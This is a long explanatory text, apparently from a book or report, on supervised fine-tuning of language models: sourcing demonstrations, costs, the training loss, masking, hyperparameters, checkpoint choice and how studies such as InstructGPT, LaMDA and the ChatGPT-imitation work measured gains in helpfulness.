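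In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) did this with prompts from LIMA and coding questions from Stack Exchange. Each prompt had the original human answer, a version that GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded while keeping the content, and an answer that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote without seeing the original. After they removed rewordings that strayed too far from the originals, 407 general prompts and 944 coding prompts remained. They fine-tuned a separate model on each version of the general answers and each version of the coding answers.

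| Answers used for training | Coding problems solved on the first try | Win rate against GPT-4 on general requests |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 26.6% | 1.9% |
| Written by people, reworded by GPT-3.5 | 29.8% | 3.6% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 31.0% | 5.7% |

GPT-4 had rated all three versions about equally helpful, and had rated GPT-3.5's own coding answers as slightly less correct than people's. Li and colleagues attribute the gains to consistency. GPT-3.5 uses similar layouts and linking phrases from one answer to the next, while each forum user writes differently. The content of its answers is also more predictable. For example, when asked about sorting algorithms, it recommends standard ones such as merge sort, whereas a person might mention Stooge sort, which is famously slow.

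The coding result is stronger evidence because running a program shows whether it works. Another model judged the answers to general requests, and it may have rated some higher just for reading like chatbot prose. Li and colleagues also trained on answers from a weaker model, Llama 2 13B, which GPT-4 had rated less helpful and less correct than people's answers. Training on them gave a win rate of 6.2% on general requests, higher than training on GPT-3.5's answers, but did not improve coding.

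The people in this experiment were mostly strangers posting on public websites. Trainers who follow one set of instructions and get feedback from the same researchers would probably write more consistently. So the experiment shows that inconsistent styles make demonstrations less effective, but not that a good team of trainers writes worse demonstrations than a model.

Model-written answers also have weaknesses. A model that gets a point of tax law wrong may repeat the error in every answer on the subject, while forty trainers are less likely to all make the same mistake. The machine-written summaries in the crowdwork studies also resembled one another much more than the human-written ones did. A developer can get some of the benefits of both by collecting varied prompts from people and having one writer, human or machine, answer them in a consistent form. This doesn't necessarily contradict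 the finding that varied wording helps, since answers can share a structure and still use a wide vocabulary.

Li and colleagues used their results to build a program that picks out consistent, high-quality answers. It selected 5,000 examples from a public collection of about 320,000. A model trained on those 5,000 had a win rate of 5.6%, compared with 3.9% for the model trained on the whole collection. Cutting the selection to 2,500 lowered the win rate to 4.1%. In coding, smaller selections from a pool of 20,000 usually gave worse results.

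### What developers use now

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) shows that human trainers may write only a small part of a current SFT mixture. Beam is a large model that anyone can download, designed mainly for coding, reasoning and work with tools. Reflection trained two specialist versions, one for these tasks and one for conversation and safe behavior. Each went through a short SFT phase followed by RL, and Reflection then combined them into a single model.

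Of the SFT examples for the conversational version, 58% were also used to train the other specialist. Reflection produced most of these by having an earlier version of Beam attempt tasks, then keeping the attempts that were correct and well executed. Another 17% taught the model to work with users and tools, and 15% were conversations. The conversations started from real users' requests in WildChat, a public dataset, but models wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages after that. For questions about long documents, Reflection sampled several answers from another model and kept the best.

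People still contributed to this mixture, though less often by writing answers for the model to copy. They wrote the original WildChat requests and some of the criteria for scoring answers about long documents. Reflection mentions handwritten answers in the examples that train Beam to say what it is and who made it, but that group, which is partly synthetic, makes up 0.48% of the examples and 0.01% of the tokens.

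Such small groups can still matter because the RL that follows can only reward a behavior that the model sometimes produces. Reflection wanted Beam to admit when it didn't know an answer, but the model rarely did this unprompted, so the company first had to add demonstrations of it. Reflection's formula for how fast RL changes a behavior includes the term π(1 − π), where π is the share of answers that already show the behavior. Raising that share from 1% to 20% makes the initial change about 16 times faster, provided the reward favors the behavior equally in both cases. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found that, in a much smaller model, SFT needed to teach only the form of an answer before RL could improve the reasoning.

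The number of SFT examples also understates how many answers a current model has been trained on. Before SFT, Reflection rewrote questions and answers from online forums and trained Beam on them. Similar material made up 40% of LIMA. So a developer may need few demonstrations for SFT partly because the model has already been trained on many similar examples.

### What 1,000 or 13,000 demonstrations might cost

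A rough budget depends mostly on how long each answer takes. InstructGPT's demonstrations averaged about 43 tokens, or some 30 words. Reading the prompt, writing an answer of that length and having someone check it might take ten minutes. The answers that Zhou and colleagues wrote averaged 334 tokens, or about 250 words, and each might take 45 minutes to research and write and 15 minutes to check. A generalist might cost $25 an hour and a specialist $100, including overheads. These times and rates are illustrative assumptions.

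| | 1,000 demonstrations | 13,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers, hours | 167 | 2,167 |
| Short answers, generalists | $4,200 | $54,000 |
| Long answers, hours | 1,000 | 13,000 |
| Long answers, generalists | $25,000 | $325,000 |
| Long answers, specialists | $100,000 | $1.3 million |

A team of 40 working full-time would write 1,000 long answers in less than a week and 13,000 in about eight weeks. Selecting existing text would reduce the cost of the 1,000 answers. Zhou and colleagues wrote only 200 of LIMA's answers, which would cost $5,000 at these rates, plus the time spent choosing and editing the rest. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, a model could write 13,000 answers of LIMA's length for about $43, so almost all the cost of a synthetic set comes from choosing the prompts and checking the results.

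If generalists write long answers, the extra 12,000 demonstrations cost $300,000. If these are similar to the first 1,000, the LIMA tests suggest that users would hardly notice a difference in ordinary conversation. In the experiment on using documents, the first 1,000 examples added 6.5 points and the next 8,625 added only 2.6. The larger set is a better purchase if it covers what the first 1,000 left out, such as follow-up questions, unusual formats or a subject in which the model does badly. Raghavendra and colleagues' copy of the model trained on math examples got about three times as many problems right as the copy trained on the same number of LIMA examples.

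## Training the model on the demonstrations

Once a company has its demonstrations, training takes five steps:

1. Put each conversation into the chat format, with its turn markers.
2. Mask the prompt, so that only the tokens of the trainer's answer count in the next step.
3. Run the model on the sequence and compute the loss, a number that is higher when the model gives the trainer's tokens lower probabilities.
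4. Change the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its predictions) slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeat with the next few examples.
5. Save copies of the model, or checkpoints, during training and choose one to keep.

One pass through all the demonstrations is called an epoch, and most developers train for more than one. They also set aside some demonstrations, the validation set, to measure the loss on answers the model has not trained on.

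### Formatting and masking

A base model has had little or no training on the markers. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes SFT as the stage that teaches a model what the markers mean and how the roles of user, assistant and system differ (the system turn holds the developer's standing instructions). Reflection likewise used Beam's SFT phase mainly to establish the format of answers and tool requests.

When the software masks the prompt, the model still reads it but isn't trained to predict it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for masking, which are that a chatbot has to write the assistant's words and not the user's, and that a model trained to predict prompts may memorize them. Masking different parts of the conversation changes whom the model imitates. For *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers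 trained a model on real chatbot conversations but masked everything except the users' messages, which produced a simulated user instead of an assistant.

Developers also choose which of the assistant's turns count toward the training loss. *Jais 3* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centered models, reports counting all of them, including requests to tools. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes counting every assistant turn for an ordinary chatbot, but only the last one for a version that reasons before answering. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes excluding control tokens as well as users' instructions. Even when control tokens are excluded, the marker that ends the assistant's turn should count, since otherwise the model gets no practice in stopping.

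Masking the prompt is a sensible convention, but the evidence for it is mixed. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) argues that a model that never trains on prompts may handle new kinds of prompt badly, and proposes weighting prompt and answer tokens differently. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), two training runs on 30,000 synthetic examples differed only in whether the prompt was masked. The model scored 38.7 with masking and 39.4 without it, a gap small enough to be chance.

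### Computing the loss

The loss on one answer is the average of −log p over its tokens:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, N is the number of tokens in the trainer's answer, and yₜ is the token at position t. The model computes the probability p of each token from the prompt and the trainer's earlier tokens. A token adds nothing to the loss if its probability is 1, and adds more as its probability gets closer to zero.

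Suppose the training set contains the camper's question about boiling an egg in the mountains, and the trainer's answer is "Slightly longer." The answer is three tokens long, not counting the marker that ends the turn.

| Trainer's token | Probability (p) | Loss (−log p) | Upward push (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| longer | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.8 |
| . | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.2 |

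The mean loss is (0.69 + 1.61 + 0.22) / 3, or about 0.84.

The last column shows how strongly training pushes on each token. A model first computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) derives that the loss raises the score of the trainer's token in proportion to 1 − p and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. The push on "longer" is the strongest, four times the push on the full stop. The push on a trainer's token cannot exceed 1, however improbable the token. *ProFit* (2026) proves, under a technical assumption, that less probable tokens also cause larger changes in the model's weights.

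Training changes a model most where the trainer wrote something the model had not predicted. This could be the most valuable word in the answer, as "longer" is here, or just an unusual phrase.

### True, false and differently worded answers

The formula does not account for whether the answer is true. If the trainer had mistakenly written "Slightly shorter," training would have raised the probability of "shorter" in the same way. If the model already gave "shorter" a probability of 0.7, the mean loss would have been only 0.42, half that of the correct answer. A low loss means that the model predicted the trainer's text well, which also happens when the text contains a misconception that the model has already learned.

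The loss can also penalize a good answer. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) shows that standard SFT sets a target of 100% for the trainer's token at each position and zero for every alternative. "A little longer" would help the camper just as much as the trainer's answer, but if the model gave "A" a probability of 0.3 as the first word, training on this demonstration would lower the score for "A".

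*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave both problems as reasons to add preference training. It pointed out that the loss does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym.

One proposed change is to multiply each token's loss by the probability the model gave it, so improbable tokens have less influence. The push then becomes p(1 − p). This reduces the effect of odd wording, but it also weakens important corrections, because a formula based only on probability can't distinguish the two. In the egg example, it cuts the push on "longer" from 0.8 to 0.16, the same as the push on the full stop.

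### When trainers answer differently

A training set combines the habits of many people. Suppose half the trainers explaining how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth begin with the first step, "Scrape", and the other half begin with sympathy, "Oh no". The model's average loss on the first token is lowest, at 0.69, when it gives "Scrape" and "Oh" a probability of 50% each. If it gave "Scrape" 99% and "Oh" 1%, the average loss would be 2.31, because the loss is very high whenever the trainer began with "Oh".

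Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, give the general form of this result. Minimizing the loss is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training text to the model:

D(P ‖ Q) = the average of log P(text) − log Q(text), over text drawn from P

P is the distribution of text that people wrote, and Q is the model's distribution. The derivation is for pretraining, but SFT uses the same loss on a different collection of text. Because the loss is averaged over what people wrote, it is high for a model that gives very little probability to something trainers do fairly often, including mistakes. If a tenth of the demonstrations are careless, the model with the lowest loss gives careless answers about a tenth of the time.

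Software can reduce this mixture by always picking the most probable token, which Stiennon and colleagues found worked best for their summaries. But this favors the most common way of answering, which may not be the best. The study's raters gave the top mark to 23% of summaries written by Reddit users and 20% of those from a model fine-tuned on such summaries, so the model roughly matched the people it imitated. After preference training, a model of the same size surpassed them, receiving the top mark for 45% of its summaries.

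### Why errors can compound

During training, the model always gets the trainer's earlier tokens as context, even where it would have written something else. In use, it continues its own text. If it begins the camper's answer with "A bit less, actually", it has to continue from a mistake the trainer never made, and good demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from such a start. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that it makes SFT models carry on reasoning from a flawed beginning.

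The problem is familiar from imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task by copying an expert. A self-driving car trained on recordings of a careful driver may drift toward the edge of the road, into a position the recordings never covered. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes how errors compound in this way. According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), if a learner departs from the expert with probability ε at each of H steps, its expected loss can grow in proportion to εH². If each error spoiled only one step, the loss would be about εH. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the loss would be about 10 steps in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The larger figure is a worst case, in which the learner can't recover from a mistake.

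One remedy is to have the expert correct the learner in situations the learner got into. For a chatbot, trainers could correct drafts the model had written. RL also reduces the mismatch, by training the model on its own outputs.

A simpler calculation is often used to argue that long answers are bound to contain errors. If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being entirely right, so 63% of such answers would contain an error. At that rate, errors would appear in 35% of 43-token answers, the average length of InstructGPT's demonstrations, and in 97% of 334-token answers, the length of those the LIMA researchers wrote.

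Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that real models don't behave like this. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context, while grammar and the nearby words largely determine the rest. They propose separate error rates for these key tokens and the others:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here n is the length of the answer and k is the number of key tokens. If 9 tokens out of 100 each have a 1% chance of error and the rest are always right, only 9% of answers contain an error. But this example also assumes far fewer errors in total than the original average of one per 100 tokens. If the average stays the same and all the errors fall on the nine key tokens, 65% of answers contain at least one. The more hopeful prediction therefore depends on models making very few errors on the other tokens,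 and on k growing more slowly than n. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all these quantities on one benchmark.

Their other objection, that errors aren't independent, is stronger. One mistake makes others that agree with it more likely, as when a model wrongly writes "A bit less" and then continues with "so it's ready sooner". When errors cluster like this, more answers are entirely free of errors for a given average error rate, but the bad ones are worse. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models doing a long series of simple steps were more likely to make a mistake when their earlier turns contained mistakes, and larger models had the same problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites tests in which the effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering. Models can also sometimes correct a mistake partway through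 an answer, which the simple calculation doesn't allow for.

### Settings for InstructGPT and newer models

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's SFT models for 16 epochs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its starting value. They also used dropout of 0.2, which randomly switches off a fifth of certain internal signals at each step and makes it harder for a model to memorize individual examples. The largest model went through about 25,000 updates of eight examples each.

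These settings produced the SFT model that OpenAI evaluated without RL. For the version it later trained with RL, OpenAI ran only two epochs of SFT and mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text.

Reports from 2026 mostly describe training for fewer epochs on more data. The table also includes settings from *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a paper on an open model with 7 billion weights.

| | Epochs | Peak learning rate | Text per update |
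|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, largest SFT model | 16 | 0.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 examples |
| *Olmo Hybrid*, chat version | 2 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 million tokens |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report*, chat version | 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.4 million tokens |
| *EngGPT2* | 5 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 sequences |

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that its SFT model performed best after about 1.5 epochs. But the number of epochs is a poor measure of how much training a model gets. Sixteen epochs of InstructGPT's data come to about 204,000 examples, counting repeats, while two epochs for Olmo Hybrid come to 4.3 million. The learning rates aren't strictly comparable either, because the models differ greatly in size and Mellum2's developers used a different update algorithm.

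A bad learning rate can ruin a training run. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) tested four rates, training a small base model for one pass on worked solutions at each. The model solved 27.0% of a set of competition math problems before training. From the lowest rate to the highest, the trained versions solved 26.4%, 13.6%, 37.5% and 0.3%. Someone who tried only the two lowest rates might have concluded that the demonstrations were useless.

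The right learning rate also depends on the training method. Many developers use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of changing all the original ones. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that LoRA reduced validation loss about 98% as much as full training did, but needed a learning rate about 33 times higher.

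Long answers can dominate training if the loss is averaged over all the counted tokens in an update, as in *Jais 3*. A 334-token answer then has about as much influence as eight 43-token answers. Bielik's developers instead adjusted the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens in each update, so four times as many tokens doubled the rate. *Jais 3* took a quarter of its SFT tokens from an earlier training stage to protect the model's general abilities.

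### Choosing a checkpoint

InstructGPT's validation loss began to rise after one epoch, the usual sign of overfitting, where a model fits its training examples at the expense of new ones. But human ratings and reward-model scores kept improving, so Ouyang and colleagues chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score on validation prompts.

A likely explanation is that the loss measures how well a model predicts one person's wording. With more training, a model may become very confident in "rub" where the trainer's answer in the validation set has "dab". If the probability of "dab" falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the loss on that word rises from 1.61 to 3.91, though the user may get an equally good answer.

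More recent results show a similar split between validation loss and task performance. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports 11 training runs for agents. Validation loss was lowest after the first epoch in ten of them, but the checkpoint that did best on practice tasks always came from the third epoch or later. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared ways to select a checkpoint on 60 runs with math problems. Selecting the one with the lowest validation loss gave accuracy 0.7 percentage points lower than keeping the last one. Selecting by the accuracy of generated answers avoided this drop, but was no better than keeping the last checkpoint.

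Validation loss gives some indication of how well a model performs. When O'Neill and colleagues trained models for one epoch at different learning rates and batch sizes, those with lower loss generally got higher grades from an AI judge. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) measured the share of programming problems that a model solved at least once in about 100 tries. On one benchmark, this share was highest and validation loss was lowest after two epochs, although the shares after one, two and three epochs differed by less than one percentage point.

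Longer training can also do harm that a test on the training task doesn't show. O'Neill and colleagues trained models on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks. Validation loss was lowest by about the second epoch, while the judge's grades held steady or rose through the eighth. But one model trained on customer support fell from 73% after two epochs to 34% after eight on a separate test of following explicit instructions. The grades may also overstate the quality of the longer runs, since the researchers built the training examples to satisfy the same judge. Replacing repeated examples with new ones lowered the validation loss in every comparison.

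Repeating training examples sometimes helps mainly by teaching the model to finish its answers. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers gave two copies of a model the same number of updates on long worked solutions. One copy trained once on 51,200 examples and got 13% of a set of hard science questions right. The other trained 16 times on 3,200 examples and got 40% right. The first copy finished only 31% of its answers, and the second finished 99%. Among finished answers, the two were about equally accurate, at 43% and 41%, though the few questions the first copy finished may have been easier.

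A developer can use validation loss to compare learning rates, but should choose the number of epochs by reading and scoring the model's answers, including answers to tasks outside the training set.

### Signs of a faulty run

Overfitting shows most clearly when a request resembles a training prompt but differs in an important way. If a demonstration lists three benefits of a herbal tea, the developer can ask the model for a single sentence giving two of the tea's risks. An overfitted model may list the three benefits anyway, or repeat long stretches of the trainer's wording. Falling scores on instructions unrelated to the training tasks are another sign of overfitting. Fewer epochs, a lower learning rate or more varied demonstrations may reduce it.

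To check for loss of variety, a developer can generate 20 answers to the same open-ended request, such as a bedtime story about a fox, and compare their openings, plots and endings with those from an earlier checkpoint. The developer can also compare answers to unrelated requests. If recipes, condolence letters and travel plans all begin with the same cheerful sentence, the model has learned a formula from the demonstrations. For problems with checkable answers, a sign of lost variety is that the model's first attempts improve while the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts falls.

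A chatbot with a broken format may print the markers, write the user's next message itself, or ignore everything before the latest message. To find the fault, developers can first inspect a training example exactly as the model receives it, with the tokens counted in the loss highlighted. The software that runs the finished chatbot must use the same format. In Nemotron-Cascade 2, for example, an empty reasoning block signals that the model should answer directly, so omitting it could put the model in the wrong mode.

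A model's answers may never end because the developer masked the end-of-turn marker or cut long demonstrations off before they finished. Too little training may also be the cause, as in the experiment on repeated data. O'Neill and colleagues saw endless output in four runs at their highest learning rate for that task.

Regular checkpoints make training faults easier to fix. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that the model's developers discarded an SFT run and rebuilt the training sequence after discovering that they had split data points incorrectly. When a later run showed signs of instability in its first epoch, they started the second epoch from a checkpoint saved before the instability began.

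## Measuring gains in helpfulness and fluency

After choosing a checkpoint, a developer still has to test whether it gives people better answers, usually with a blind paired comparison. A rater sees a prompt and two answers, without knowing which model produced each, and picks the better one. Software randomizes the order of the answers so that a rater who tends to favor the first one doesn't consistently help either model.

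A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins. Evenly matched models would each win 50%. When OpenAI's trainers compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning answers were, because a win counts the same whether the losing answer ignored the question or just had a clumsier last sentence. The rate also depends on the opponent, the prompts and how researchers count ties. LIMA's 43% against GPT-4, for example, includes ties.

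### How much of InstructGPT's gain came from SFT

Ouyang and colleagues compared the other models with the largest SFT model because it performed near the middle. Raters liked plain GPT-3 least, followed by GPT-3 prompted with carefully written worked examples, then the SFT model, and they liked the models with preference training most. All the models in this table are the size of the largest GPT-3.

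| Comparison | Win rate of the first model | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT against GPT-3 | 85% | 5.7 to 1 |
| InstructGPT against GPT-3 with worked examples | 71% | 2.4 to 1 |
| InstructGPT against the SFT model | 73.4% | 2.8 to 1 |
| SFT model against GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 70.2% | 2.4 to 1 |
| SFT model against GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 73.2% | 2.7 to 1 |
| InstructGPT against GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 78% | 3.5 to 1 |
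| InstructGPT against GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 79% | 3.8 to 1 |

The 85% and 71% figures are for the finished InstructGPT model, so they include the effect of preference training. So does OpenAI's best-known result, that raters preferred a 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size.

Ouyang and colleagues show the SFT model's results against GPT-3 only on a chart, but the other results allow a rough estimate of its win rate. If odds multiply from one comparison to the next, dividing InstructGPT's odds against GPT-3 (5.67) by its odds against the SFT model (2.76) gives the SFT model odds of about 2 to 1 against GPT-3, a win rate of 67%. The same rule predicts odds of 6.5 to 1 for InstructGPT against the FLAN model (2.76 × 2.36), but the measured odds were only 3.5 to 1. If the rule is off by the same factor for GPT-3, the SFT model's win rate was closer to 80%. Even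 67% would be a large gain from about 13,000 demonstrations.

The comparisons with FLAN and T0 are better evidence about the demonstrations. All three models started from the same GPT-3 and had only SFT, but the FLAN and T0 versions trained on about a million examples each. Raters still preferred the model trained on trainers' answers, by odds of more than 2 to 1, so Ouyang and colleagues' description of the other two as "slightly worse" seems too mild. The FLAN and T0 models beat plain GPT-3 and roughly matched GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt.

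The SFT model had some advantages in this comparison. The test prompts came from the same kind of customers as some of its training prompts, and the people who wrote its demonstrations also judged the answers. Many of the test prompts were direct instructions written for earlier InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results were similar.

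OpenAI's toxicity results show why one score isn't enough. An automatic test, on which lower scores mean less toxic text, gave GPT-3 0.233, the SFT model 0.199 and InstructGPT 0.196, so almost all the improvement came from SFT. But people who judged the models' continuations of potentially offensive passages found the SFT model's the least toxic and also liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the SFT model may have produced very short or broken text, which is less likely to contain anything offensive.

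### LaMDA's separate ratings

Google had already measured how fine-tuning changed several qualities of a chatbot's replies. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of conversational models, the largest with 137 billion weights. Crowdworkers judged replies one at a time instead of choosing between two. Five of them rated each reply, and it counted as having a quality if at least three agreed that it did.

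A reply was sensible if it made sense and didn't contradict anything earlier in the conversation. It was specific if it suited this conversation and not dozens of others. "Me too", in reply to "I love Eurovision", is sensible but not specific. It was interesting if it was likely to catch someone's attention, or was unexpected, witty or insightful. Sensibleness alone would be a poor measure, because a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70% on it.

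Groundedness was the share of replies that an authoritative source could support, out of all replies that made claims about the outside world.

| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 billion weights, no fine-tuning | 80.2% | 49.8% | 15.8% | 57.9% |
| 137 billion, tuned for quality and safety | 92.8% | 77.1% | 23.2% | 67.9% |
| 137 billion, also tuned to use a search tool | 92.3% | 79.0% | 25.7% | 73.2% |
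| 2 billion, with all the fine-tuning | 81.8% | 74.8% | 23.4% | 53.0% |

The smallest tuned model beat the largest untuned one on all three measures of conversational quality, but its replies were less often grounded. Fine-tuning could make up for a smaller model's weaknesses in conversation more easily than for its lack of knowledge, even when the model had a search tool.

Thoppilan and colleagues also had crowdworkers write replies to the same conversations. The largest finished model scored close to the crowdworkers on several measures and above them on interestingness. It scored well below them on safety, and on groundedness when the crowdworkers could use search tools. The human standard was not very high, since the crowdworkers had little training and no incentive to write well.

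LaMDA's gains came from selecting training data and replies as well as from imitating demonstrations. Google first used crowdworkers' ratings to train the model to score replies. It used these scores to select 800,000 conversational turns from 2.5 million in the original training text, then fine-tuned the model to produce replies like them. In use, the model generated several candidate replies, discarded unsafe ones and chose the one with the highest predicted quality. The published results don't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of choosing among candidates.

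The search training was closer to SFT with human trainers. Crowdworkers looked up the model's claims and rewrote its replies to fit what they found, and the model learned to imitate their searches and corrections. This stage raised groundedness from 67.9% to 73.2%.

In another test, Google had the model play Mount Everest and answer questions about itself. Raters counted a reply as helpful only if they found it useful and had checked that it was correct. The finished model's replies were helpful 65% of the time, compared with 18% for the untuned model. The finished model stayed in character 91% of the time, and the untuned model 85%. Because the raters had to check the facts, this test gives better evidence of helpfulness than asking them only which reply they preferred.

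### What SFT adds to text that is already fluent

The grammar of base models' output rarely needed improvement. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had people rate summaries from ten language models. The researchers didn't ask about fluency, because the models' output was already mostly fluent. Raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 for relevance and for coherence, or how well it held together.

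On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the largest GPT-3 scored 2.65 for coherence and 3.50 for relevance. OpenAI's instruction-tuned version scored 4.15 and 4.60. Even a tuned model with an estimated 350 million weights scored 4.02 and 4.26, higher than the largest GPT-3.

One of the articles was about a pink Hermès handbag on sale for £140,000. GPT-3's summary was readable, though it wrongly called the bag the most expensive in the world. GPT-3 then added, on a new line, "What is the main idea of the article?" Each sentence was fluent, but the output had turned from a summary into something like a school worksheet. The tuned model wrote a summary and added nothing after it.

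Much of this improvement was possible without fine-tuning. When Zhang and colleagues put five example summaries in GPT-3's prompt, its scores rose to 3.95 for coherence and 4.34 for relevance. This supports OpenAI's view that fine-tuning mostly makes existing abilities easier to use. The experiment can't isolate the effect of SFT, because Zhang and colleagues had to infer how OpenAI trained the tuned models, and some may have had further training after SFT.

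Once a model answers the request in clear sentences, the remaining gains are in organization and tone. A user who asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth may find numbered steps easier to follow than a paragraph, and a calm tone more pleasant than a joke. SFT is good at making these improvements, but a model can learn to lay out numbered steps without learning whether one of them will scorch the cloth.

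### Models that imitated ChatGPT

The best-known demonstration of this problem used answers from ChatGPT instead of human trainers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested claims that cheap open models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT after training on its output. They collected conversations people had posted online, along with ChatGPT's answers from two other sources, and fine-tuned base models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of this text.

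About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitation models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's. They rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers had left out programming questions because crowdworkers couldn't reliably judge the answers.

The imitation models had learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of the base model's answers and 98% of the imitation model's. Training also brought the answers much closer to ChatGPT's in length.

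Imitation training did not similarly improve scores on tests of factual knowledge, problem solving and programming. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-weight base model scored 20, the imitation model 15 and ChatGPT 31. More imitation data had little effect on the crowdworkers' ratings and did not improve the test scores, but a larger base model improved both.

In one example, Gudibande and colleagues asked ChatGPT and the imitation model how one machine learning method, actor-critic, improves on another, REINFORCE. Both answers opened with an overview, listed several differences and closed with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the researchers describe the imitation model's as completely inaccurate, though only a reader who knew the subject would notice.

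The fall from 20 to 15 may exaggerate the loss of knowledge. On Natural Questions, an answer earns credit only if it exactly matches an accepted one, so a chat-trained model can lose points for giving a correct answer in a full sentence. InstructGPT's SFT model had a similar problem on DROP, a reading comprehension test. It scored 15.8 to GPT-3's 27.5 when the prompt contained no examples, but the two models scored about the same, 35.9 and 35.3, when examples were included.

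Narrower fine-tuning, on 6,000 short factual questions that ChatGPT had written and answered, did raise the 13-billion-weight model's score on Natural Questions, to 27. Part of the gain may have come from practice at giving answers in the expected form. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation works far better for a specific task than for matching ChatGPT in general.

Human trainers' demonstrations could have a different effect, since they differ from ChatGPT's answers in content and variety. But this study used ordinary SFT and the kind of raters many studies rely on. If raters can strongly prefer a model's answers while its test scores stay flat, a high preference score doesn't show that a model trained on human answers became more accurate.

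### Confidence and length

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They gave several chatbots hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers, who were told to use Google or Wikipedia, checked the answers for factual errors. The researchers then carefully checked a smaller set themselves to better estimate the true error rate.

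| Style of answer | Errors found by crowdworkers | Errors found by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These figures are the share of answers, excluding refusals, that were marked as containing a factual error. The researchers marked errors most often in the authoritative answers, while the crowdworkers marked them least often there. The cautious answers were often shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their checks were not perfectly neutral, but the gap is large enough that this is unlikely to explain it.

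Answers that seemed more assertive also tended to get higher overall quality ratings. The correlation was 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which caused which, since being good may make an answer seem more assertive.

The crowdworkers had trouble rating each quality separately. In some trials, the researchers showed them an answer that belonged to a different prompt. This should have lowered its score for relevance but not for factual accuracy, yet the crowdworkers marked more factual errors in it. Raters who decide that an answer is bad may expect to find other faults in it, and when they are unsure about a pleasant answer, they may assume it is correct.

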